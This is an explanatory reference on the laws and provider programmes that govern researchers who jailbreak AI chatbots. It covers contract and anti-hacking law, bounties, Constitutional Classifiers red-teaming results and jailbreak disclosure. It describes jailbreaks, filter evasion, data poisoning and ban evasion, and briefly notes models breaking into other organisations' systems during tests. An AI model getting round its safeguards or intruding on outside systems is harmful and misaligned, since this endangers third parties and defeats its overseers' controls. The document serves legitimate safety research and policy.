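A provider can close an account without proving anything, but to win a lawsuit it has to prove every element of a legal claim. If a researcher tries jailbreaks through an account she pays for, breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove and usually the least serious. Anti-hacking laws carry much heavier penalties, but lawyers disagree about whether they cover jailbreaks.

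### Breach of contract

A provider that sues a researcher for breach of contract must show that they had a contract and that she broke it. To recover more than a token sum, it must also show that the breach caused a loss. The contract is rarely in doubt for a paying customer, who will normally have clicked to accept the terms when she signed up. US courts generally enforce such agreements even if the customer never read them. The breach is also easy to show if the researcher deliberately entered jailbreaks without permission.

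Loss is harder to prove. The chemist paid for her requests, so the provider can't easily claim the cost of answering them. It could claim for the staff time spent investigating her account, though it employs people to review flagged accounts anyway. If she publishes her results and customers leave, the loss may be large, but she could argue that they left because of the flaw and not because she found it. A court could also order her to stop, but the provider can stop her itself by suspending her account.

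The contract may matter more if a third party is harmed. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood in November 2025. All six made users liable for both their inputs and the model's outputs, particularly when third parties complained, and no provider accepted liability for either. If the chemist published a jailbroken answer that libelled a colleague, the provider could cite its terms to argue that she should bear the cost.

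Two people checked each service's terms against a list of 59 questions, and an adjudicator resolved their disagreements, so the team's account of what the terms contain is fairly reliable. The team also argues that many of these terms are potentially unfair under EU consumer law, but a court might reject that argument.

Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. Pandit and colleagues argue that the liability terms are unbalanced because users must answer for outputs from a model that only the provider controls, and get no guidance on how to do so. Providers, meanwhile, promise nothing about quality and can change the service without notice. The researchers say outright that DeepSeek's rule applying only Chinese law, wherever the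 customer lives, is unfair.

These arguments would probably be of limited help to a guardrail researcher. A court could strike out the liability clause and leave the ban on jailbreaking in place. The ban is easier to defend because a customer can comply by not attempting a jailbreak. The directive also protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so a hobbyist could rely on it more easily than a university chemist doing her job.

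Davidson and colleagues left open whether every major provider bans breaching guardrails. Pandit and colleagues found explicit prohibitions on jailbreaking and reverse engineering in all the terms except Google's. But they counted only documents that the terms described as part of the contract, so Google may have a similar rule elsewhere. They also found that Mistral, which runs Le Chat, forbids a "customer" to report a serious incident to an authority unless AI law requires it. It's unclear whether this covers individual users, but if it does, a researcher could breach Mistral's terms by telling a regulator what she found.

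### Unauthorised access and *Van Buren*

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows both criminal prosecution and lawsuits by victims. Its central offence is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. Courts have read the Act's term "protected computer" to include effectively anything connected to the internet, so a provider's servers qualify. The dispute is over authorisation, which the Act does not explain, an omission that EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) criticises.

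Before 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether someone could exceed authorised access just by breaking a rule in a contract. If so, anyone who broke a website's terms of service might have committed a federal crime. Academics challenged the Act for this reason in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. They planned to give employment websites false information, against the sites' terms, to test whether the sites discriminated by race and gender. Security Boulevard reported in April 2020 that the court had ruled that breaching terms of service did not by itself violate the Act. The case is probably the closest precedent for guardrail researchers, since the academics also wanted to test a commercial service in a way its owner prohibited.

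The Supreme Court addressed the wider disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had used his own login to look up information in a police database, intending to sell it to a buyer who turned out to be part of an FBI sting. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access, but the Court ruled 6–3 in his favour, according to the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*.

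The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so the gate was up, and his improper purpose did not make his access a crime under this provision. He would have exceeded his authorised access if he had obtained information from areas of the computer that were off limits to him, such as files, folders or databases. The Court declined to decide whether a gate must be technical or could also be created by a contract.

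This reasoning helps the chemist, since she has a paid account and may send the model any number of prompts. Breaking a rule about what she may ask looks more like Van Buren's misuse of a database than a break-in. But she also got past a filter, and someone could argue that the filter was a gate.

### What counts as an area of a language model?

Albert, Penney and Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, applied *Van Buren* to attacks on language models. Their term "prompt injection" includes what this reference calls jailbreaking. They think an attacker who has no permission to use the model at all almost surely breaks the law by getting information out of it. If the attacker has an account, the answer depends on whether the model has separate "areas", and they find support for two different readings in the Supreme Court's opinion.

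On one reading, a person exceeds her access only if she enters an area that is closed to her. Someone who types a jailbreak uses only the input box she is allowed to use, so she hasn't exceeded her access. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret, which is wrong but doesn't involve entering the house.

On the other reading, a tester violates the Act if she obtains information from an off-limits area, even if she does so from an area she is allowed to use. The model could then count as a separate area from the input box, and a safety filter might be enough to put the model's contents off limits. Albert and colleagues conclude that there is a reasonable case that even good-faith testing violates the Act, but that courts could read it more narrowly. They also explore a First Amendment defence, since most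 prompts are written in ordinary language.

Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that deliberately bypassing a model's restrictions is access without authorisation. His main comparison is with SQL injection, in which an attacker manipulates a database into revealing or changing data that its code would normally protect. Orin Kerr, a specialist in computer crime law, considers SQL injection illegal, and Kilovaty thinks prompt injection should be treated the same way.

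The comparison is strongest when a jailbreak extracts existing information that the provider keeps private, such as its hidden instructions to the model or personal details from the training data. It's weaker for the chemist, whose answer about nerve agents didn't exist until the model wrote it. Kilovaty replies that it makes little difference whether information was stored or newly generated. That may be right about whether she "obtained information", but it doesn't show that the information came from an area closed to her.

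Kerr distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump", and it is hard to tell which a guardrail is. If courts adopted this distinction, a provider would have a better claim against someone who broke strong guardrails than against someone who broke weak ones. Researchers would then take the greatest legal risk when testing the best-defended models, whose failures are often the most informative.

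The narrower reading seems more persuasive for ordinary jailbreaks from a paid account, because the chemist uses the same input box and model as every other customer. But Albert and colleagues warn that good intentions wouldn't protect her if a court disagreed. The Act requires that she meant to access the computer without authorisation, but generally not that she meant any harm.

Her position also becomes much worse if the provider bans her and she opens another account, because she could no longer say that she was allowed to access the system. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. That ruling came before *Van Buren*, but a provider could compare a suspension notice to the letter.

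### Damage, loss and poisoned data

The CFAA also contains offences that require damage, which it defines as impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system.

| What must be proved | Jailbreaks from a paid account | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly sending information, code or a command, and intentionally causing damage | Unlikely, because the model still works as before | Arguable if it degrades a model that others use |
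| Accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage | Unlikely, because she has access and causes no damage | Unlikely if she uses an ordinary account or only publishes web pages |
| Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing both damage and loss | Unlikely, even after a ban, because she causes no damage | Unlikely if she uses an ordinary account or only publishes web pages |

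Courts generally don't treat the disclosure of information as damage, so a jailbroken answer may not count as damage under the Act even if it is embarrassing or dangerous. The last two offences also apply only to someone who had no authorisation at all, not to someone who exceeded it.

Data poisoning is closer to damage because it changes the model. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) concluded that one such attack could plausibly violate the CFAA. A fine-tuning customer normally alters only her own version of the model, so the first offence in the table is more plausible for someone who posts poisoned pages on the web, which could alter the provider's model. She hasn't accessed the provider's computers, but that offence doesn't require access. A prosecutor would still have to prove that she intended to cause damage.

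A provider that brings its own CFAA claim also usually needs at least $5,000 in losses. The Act's definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an offence, so the cost of engineers' time might be enough to reach that threshold. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court suggested limiting losses to "technological harms". Pfefferkorn (2022), in *New law journal article on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, found that lower courts had followed this suggestion only where their own precedents were already narrow. The losses a provider can count may therefore depend on where it sues. Whatever its losses, it would still have to show that the researcher violated the Act.

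### The 2022 charging policy

A Justice Department policy could protect the chemist from federal charges under the CFAA. In May 2022, the department told prosecutors to decline a CFAA case if the available evidence showed that the defendant's conduct was, and was meant to be, good-faith security research, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023).

Under the definition of such research that Longpre and colleagues quote, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. She must do so in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public, and the resulting information must be used primarily to promote security or safety. A chemist who tested a chatbot, kept the dangerous answers private and told the provider would have a good argument that she met these conditions, and a much better one than someone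 who posted a working jailbreak for nerve agents.

But it isn't clear that every guardrail test looks for a "security flaw". Getting a model to produce weapons instructions may qualify, while testing whether it makes racist remarks probably doesn't. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that existing protections may not cover research on discrimination, inaccuracy or toxicity. Longpre and colleagues had to widen the department's definition to cover what they call safety research.

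The policy governs only federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a provider from suing. States have their own laws, including one in California that closely resembles the CFAA. Albert and colleagues add that the department could change its policy at any time.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses the order in connection with incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The order doesn't obviously apply to someone who jailbreaks a chatbot and reads the answer, since she hasn't used AI to break into anything.

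Legal exposure matters more for anyone who tests agents, because agents can act on other computers. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company which disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves it able to reach outside networks could be liable for recklessness. They cite a 1991 decision that upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread across university and military computers without further direction from him. The same argument could apply to a researcher who gets an agent to ignore its guardrails and leaves it connected to the internet, where it damages a stranger's server. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment and containment measures before they reduce any safeguards, which would be sensible for an independent tester too.

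### Lying to a chatbot

Many jailbreaks involve a lie, such as claiming to be a doctor or a police officer. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) identifies guardrail testing as one kind of research that may involve giving a model false information, and considers the risk under anti-fraud laws.

Federal wire fraud requires a scheme to get money or property by deception over electronic communications. If the chemist pretends to be a hospital toxicologist but pays the normal price and receives only text, there seems to be little basis for a fraud charge. The case would be stronger if she tricked a shop's chatbot into issuing a refund and kept the money. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* notes that wire fraud could cover many attacks on AI that cause financial losses, even where the CFAA does not. A tester can reduce this risk by using a simulated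 shop or getting the owner's agreement before any money changes hands.

### Section 1201 and the exemption that failed

Section 1201 of US copyright law was written to protect digital works from copying. It generally prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024). Breaking a film's encryption is a typical example. Anyone suing the chemist under Section 1201 would have to show that the model or its software is a copyrighted work, that the guardrail controls access to it, and that her jailbreak circumvented the guardrail.

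Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's recommendation. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for one covering research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that the Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in favour of protecting such research, and that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration supported an exemption.

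The Copyright Office refused the exemption because it thought section 1201 was not causing the researchers' difficulties. Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Office, attributed them to companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns", according to the final rule quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*.

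Some of the evidence submitted in favour of an exemption supports her point. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), a group that campaigns for legal protection for security research, cited researchers who ran only a small jailbreak experiment because they feared rate limits and account suspension. An exemption from copyright law would not have stopped a company from imposing either.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy nevertheless called the reasoning good news. The Office had concluded that three common practices do not by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, creating a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits. This makes sense for jailbreaks, since the chemist still only sends and receives text and has no more access to the model's code than any other customer.

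The decision was only a partial win for researchers because it gave them an interpretation rather than an exemption. A court can disagree with the Copyright Office, and the interpretation doesn't cover someone who breaks encryption to reach a model's files. It also doesn't affect other laws, so opening a new account after a ban may not violate section 1201 but could still be unauthorised access under the CFAA.

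The next round is under way, for exemptions due to run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives 24 August 2026 as the deadline for petitions. On 28 October, the Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions and one contested renewal into ten classes, and set 7 December as the deadline for the first comments. Its summary doesn't give the subject of every class, so it doesn't show whether AI researchers have asked for an exemption again.

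### Microsoft's case over stolen keys

Microsoft brought the best-known lawsuit over bypassed AI safeguards in December 2024, in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that a group had stolen access keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service, built software that used those keys to generate images while evading the service's filters, and sold access to others. It later named four of the defendants, who it said lived in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its claims included violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

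The CFAA fits the alleged conduct much more easily than the chemist's. Someone who uses a stolen key has no permission to be on the system, so a court doesn't have to decide whether a filter is a gate or whether a model has areas. The customers who owned the keys are also clear victims. A win for Microsoft on these facts would therefore be little guide to how a court would treat a researcher who used her own account. But Microsoft relied on section 1201 two months after the Copyright Office's ruling, which suggests that providers haven't given up on that law, at least where other conduct accompanies the jailbreak.

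### The UK and the EU

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to access a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The offence doesn't require getting past a security measure, and Parliament passed the Act without a defence for good-faith research. A prosecutor could point to the usage policy as evidence that the chemist knew the provider did not consent. She could reply that the provider had consented to her sending prompts and receiving answers, and that a jailbreak involves no other kind of access.

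EU law gives her somewhat more to rely on. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access "without right" where the person infringes a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Its preamble adds that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. The chemist would therefore want to argue that a guardrail isn't a security measure, because it restricts what a model will write and doesn't control access. But the directive only sets a minimum, so individual countries can have stricter laws.

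### Has a provider sued a researcher?

There is no well-known example of a provider suing a good-faith researcher for testing a model's guardrails. Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no court had ruled on how the CFAA applies to frontier AI models, so a provider is unlikely to have won such a case under that law before then. A suit that was settled privately might have attracted little attention.

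Albert and colleagues describe an occasion when a provider came close to treating prompts as hacking. After the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court in February 2024 to dismiss parts of the case, claiming that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms. OpenAI was defending itself and did not sue over the prompts, but the filing shows that a provider may describe adversarial prompting as hacking when it has a reason to.

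Companies can also pressure researchers without suing them. Albert and colleagues cite an online archive of legal threats against security researchers that goes back decades. A threat can work even when the legal claim is weak, because a student would have to pay a lawyer to find out that it is.

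## Testing with the provider's permission

A researcher who gets the provider's permission first avoids most of these legal problems, since she isn't breaching the terms and can show that her access was authorised. Several programmes seem to offer permission, but only some let her attack the guardrails. Others relax the guardrails so that approved users can do other work.

| Route | Who may enter | Attacks on guardrails | Publication |
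|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Accepted applicants | Allowed, for biology | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Allowed, for biology | Restricted by a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Anyone who applies | Jailbreaks excluded, some prompt injection included | Depends on the programme's rules |
| Anthropic's verification programmes | Vetted professionals and organisations | Not allowed | No special rule for guardrail findings |
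| Contracted evaluation | Whoever the provider chooses | Allowed within the agreed scope | Depends on the agreement |

### Bounties for jailbreaks

Before August 2024, Anthropic ran a small invitation-only programme that paid for reports of safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. That month it expanded the programme to test a defence it hadn't yet released, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A follow-up on a newer unreleased version offered up to $25,000. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly overstated the case when it reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found such flaws.

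The current version, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), runs continuously and pays up to $35,000. Anyone can apply. Anthropic gives accepted applicants a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced model, with the same classifiers as the public version. They may use this copy only for authorised red teaming. Anthropic bases the payment on how detailed and accurate the answers they obtain are.

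Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. They also can't discuss the questions, the models or the classifiers. The terms don't say that Anthropic owns the findings, but they let the company indefinitely use, share and publish whatever participants submit.

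OpenAI runs a similar programme. In July, it turned a series of temporary biology bounties into a permanent private one and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

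The target has changed between rounds, so success in one doesn't mean the same as success in another. In 2025, a single prompt had to get answers to ten questions about biology and chemistry. From the second round that year onward, the stated challenge also required that the attack not trigger moderation. By April 2026, there were five questions, all about biology.

Neither company's standing bounty would help the chemist, because her question is about nerve agents and both programmes are now about biology. OpenAI (2026) launched a separate public bounty for safety flaws in March. It excludes jailbreaks but covers ways to evade account bans, as well as prompt injections that hijack someone else's agent, if they work at least half the time. A researcher studying account monitoring may therefore be able to test with OpenAI's permission, although one studying refusals can't.

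Anthropic has also opened a separate programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. The programme is on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. Google's reward programme for AI vulnerabilities excluded jailbreaks when it began in October 2025, so it did not cover the kind of flaw FAR.AI later found in Gemini.

### Programmes that relax the guardrails

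Guardrail researchers may misread the names of the verification programmes. The Red Team Access tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, is for red teams that use Claude to attack computer networks with the network operators' permission, not for those who test Claude itself. Under the programme, Claude blocks fewer of these users' security requests, but Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, including the ban on jailbreaking Claude.

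The programme has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. It is the only tier open to individuals, who must prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and exploit development, for up to 75 people in an organisation that can document its security work. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers systems such as power grids and aircraft software, and Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government.

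This is an improvement for the security engineer who wants to test her own company's website. If Claude refuses to help, she can apply to have the block lifted instead of looking for a way around it. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes block work a tier allows, so she may still meet refusals after approval. She would then have to report the mistake or do the work without Claude's help. By default, she must also let Anthropic retain her data so that it can monitor for misuse.

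Anthropic's usage policy also names a Life Sciences Verification Program, about which less is public. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes what is probably the same programme or a closely related one, which would give access to the advanced biology capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. Anthropic had developed that programme with the US government and expected to open it to scientists soon. It could let scientists explain sensitive work openly, which would be safer for them than hiding its purpose, as some users Anthropic blocked had done.

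Fewer biologists probably need special access now than when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic started with a very broad biology filter because narrowing it first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses. Anthropic says that, as a result, Fable 5 now passes about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*.

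None of this lets the chemist measure how well the guardrails work. If Anthropic relaxed a filter for her, it would remove part of what she wanted to test. The same problem arises when Anthropic exempts users from its classifiers after checking their organisation's legitimacy and security practices. A model without filters would be a useful point of comparison, but she would need separate authorisation to jailbreak the ordinary version.

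Research access programmes reduce the cost of testing, but they don't by themselves authorise it. Anthropic gives AI researchers free credits that could pay for thousands of requests. A researcher whose project depends on jailbreaks should describe them in her application and get explicit written approval before she starts testing.

### Evaluators whom the provider chooses

Providers give their most extensive access to a few organisations. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research nonprofit METR among those that have tested its models. It also commissions specialists such as the child-safety organisation Thorn. It used Thorn's advice on the signs of grooming to update its classifiers and train its models. For eligible outside evaluations, Anthropic uses a setting that stops it from storing the content, so testers can use questions they don't want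 the company to keep.

Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would give designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. These partners could find weaknesses before the public has the models.

A government institute doesn't depend on Anthropic for funding, so it is more independent than a paid contractor. But it still needs the company's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and it may not get that cooperation again after publishing something damaging.

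### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

The best-documented example of permitted testing is Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, which are input and output filters trained on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company invited 405 people through HackerOne to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

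Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the paper's headline figure of more than 3,000 hours is conservative. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model. When the team required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, nobody got answers to more than six.

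One report had seemed to succeed because a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had correctly flagged an answer. An outsider could have noticed the extra text, but only Anthropic could check the filter's decision and find the cause.

The prototype refused far more requests than later versions, so Anthropic built a more practical version, the one with the 0.38% rate of extra refusals. In automated tests involving chemical weapons, a model protected by this version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

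The results from thousands of hours of human testing come from the strict prototype, while the low refusal rate comes from the later version. The paper doesn't show that one system achieved both.

Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week in February 2025, as a challenge with eight levels. Four people passed every level, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, the kind of attack that the invited testers had missed. The public wasn't necessarily better at finding such attacks, because the two groups attacked different versions with different questions. Still, the result shows why one unsuccessful bounty, even a large one, is weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

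Cunningham and colleagues ran further bounties on three successive designs, using eight questions. They called an attack high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Design | Requests by testers | High-risk attacks found | Requests per high-risk attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | About 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | About 113,000 |
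| The same approach with a cheaper first check | 569,000 | 5 | About 114,000 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest design got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Testers found these four after an average of 27 hours, and found one such attack on the second design after 100 hours.

The apparently large improvement rests on few discoveries. If the first two designs were equally easy to break and each discovery were independent, the second would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The third result makes a real improvement more likely, although Anthropic had changed the questions and the payments by then.

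In the bounty for the third design, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions about as fully as an unprotected model would. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this only in a footnote, but it matters for interpreting a bounty, because money and permission weren't enough to find the weakness without people who had the right skills and tools.

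Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours on the final design, which flags 0.05% of real traffic. None got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. In July 2026, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak against its newest classifiers. FAR.AI failed to find one in Fable 5 that month, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement. This result is valuable because FAR.AI was free to report a jailbreak if it had found one.

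### The 2023 White House commitment

At the White House in July 2023, leading AI companies voluntarily promised to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Stanford HAI judged in February 2025 that companies had kept this promise unevenly. Some paid for reports of security flaws in their AI systems, but few strongly encouraged safety research or gave researchers concrete protection.

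HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* reproduced a message in which Anthropic presented its 2024 bounty as part of meeting its White House commitments. The claim was reasonable, and the standing bounties of 2026 strengthen it. Researchers can now earn tens of thousands of dollars for a kind of flaw that almost nobody paid for in 2023.

But the companies have kept their promise to encourage discovery by third parties mostly for a narrow class of findings. They reward people who answer their biology questions and report the results privately. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group, or whether it can be made to help a stalker, gets much less encouragement. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing is also hard to reconcile with the promise, unless the promise covers only third parties the company has already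 approved.

### What permission can't supply

Testers who have permission can get early access and internal evidence that outsiders usually lack. Cunningham and colleagues used weaknesses that testers had found in the older filters to design the replacement. If an outsider had broken the same filters after release, people with worse intentions might already have been using the attack.

Permission also makes dangerous findings easier to handle. A working universal jailbreak for biology, or the answers it produces, could help someone make a weapon. The case for keeping both confidential is strong, and most independent researchers would presumably do so without a contract.

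The non-disclosure agreements restrict more than this argument justifies. Reporting how many people tried to break a model, how long they spent and how often they succeeded would give an attacker little help. Anthropic publishes such figures about its own tests. A participant who thought the company had described the results too favourably would need its permission to publish a different account.

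Anthropic treats conventional security flaws differently from jailbreaks. In its bounty programme for software vulnerabilities, which excludes jailbreaks, it supports researchers' right to disclose what they find and asks them to coordinate the timing. The difference is partly justified, since a software flaw often stops being dangerous once the company fixes it, while a jailbreak may still work on other companies' models. That is a good reason to withhold the prompt, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that someone found a jailbreak.

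Comparing companies is also difficult. Suppose a researcher joins both Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties and breaks one model in a day but fails to break the other in a month. The public would benefit from knowing this, but she can't publish it without the companies' consent. Even with their consent, the comparison would be poor because each company chose its own questions and standard for success. FAR.AI could rank four providers because it used the same test on all of them and didn't need any of them to approve the result.

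The most serious limit may be that the provider chooses the questions, because it is unlikely to pay for research into a risk it has overlooked. A researcher can propose such a project, but if the provider declines, she can only drop it, move to an open-weight model or test without permission.

### Embedded evaluators and required audits

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This could solve the access problem almost completely, because evaluators working inside a company might see the logs, test each layer separately and learn about weaknesses the company had found but not published.

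Whether they could fill the rest of the gap depends on their terms. If a company selected them, set their questions and approved their reports, they would be contracted evaluators with better access. They would be far more useful if they could investigate anything they considered important and publish a summary, with dangerous details removed, even if the company objected. An organisation that worked inside both companies could also run the same test on both, provided its agreements let it publish the comparison.

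A company can't refuse the audits that Illinois requires, whereas it can abandon a voluntary pledge. But an auditor may only check whether a company follows its own written safety procedures. If those procedures never required anything stronger, a company could pass with guardrails that a skilled person can break in an afternoon. To close this gap, the auditor would have to attack the guardrails or commission someone who can.

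Both arrangements would also rely on a few approved organisations. These organisations could do much more thorough work than the chemist, but she would still need permission to ask a question they hadn't thought of.

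## From a finding to a response: disclosure and severity ratings

Suppose the chemist finds a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. She then has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. Software security has had a standard answer to these questions for decades, but that answer doesn't fit guardrails well.

### How coordinated disclosure works

A researcher who finds a software flaw usually reports it privately to the company that makes the product, gives the company a limited time to repair it, often a few months, and then publishes. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. The delay protects users, and the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to hurry.

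A coordinator can help when a flaw affects several companies' products. The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports since 1988. It arranges repairs among the affected companies and publishes an advisory when the repairs are ready. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave write in AI Frontiers that this arrangement was a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors. Under it, no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

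Disclosure assumes that the company can repair the flaw. A software company can correct the faulty code and send out an update, but a model provider can only train the model or its filters to resist the attack, and a reworded version may still work. Google has argued that jailbreaks don't belong in a disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims could be true, since a provider may be able to block a known attack quickly without removing the underlying weakness. A provider also can't repair the copies of an open-weight model that people already have.

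A jailbreak can also work on several providers' models. If the chemist tells only one provider and publishes after it responds, she gives attackers a working method against the others. If she tells them all, she may have to wait for the slowest to respond before publishing. If she found the jailbreak through a bounty, her non-disclosure agreement may forbid her to tell a second provider.

The chemist's evidence is also dangerous, because the proof that her jailbreak works is an accurate set of instructions for a chemical weapon, which remains dangerous after the provider has blocked the jailbreak. Many software flaws, by contrast, can be demonstrated harmlessly, for example by crashing a program. She could send the provider her method and a redacted answer and let it reproduce the rest, but she would need a secure way to send even that.

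### Where she could send it

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading providers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. For weapons jailbreaks, the route was their bounty programmes, which require researchers to be accepted and to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other providers.

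Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down button, they got no acknowledgement and could not track their report. Neither that button nor Google's legal complaints form let them describe a method rather than a particular answer.

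Barton-Cooper has been in nearly the same position as the chemist. In October 2025, he emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may fear creating a record that could be used to sue them for negligence. That is plausible, but there is no evidence that it explains this case, and understaffing could also explain the lack of a personal reply.

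Longpre and colleagues proposed a more general solution in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want researchers to use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of engagement, so that a provider can reproduce a problem and decide how urgent it is. They want providers to run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, with legal protection for researchers. They also call for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

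A standard report would record which model and version the chemist tested, what went wrong and how to reproduce it. A second provider could then check its own model for the same problem. The shared infrastructure would save her from finding the right person at each company, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave say has often required personal contacts. But each additional recipient makes the jailbreak more likely to leak, so whoever ran the system would have to restrict who saw the dangerous details.

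Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose addressing this with an independent clearinghouse that would verify who submitted a report, grade its severity and tell every affected provider and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Providers would have a limited period to respond before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how long each provider took to fix problems, which would put pressure on slow ones without revealing any attack. Part of this already exists in FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from several US universities released in July 2026. It sends reports about AI flaws into CERT's existing process, though providers don't have to respond.

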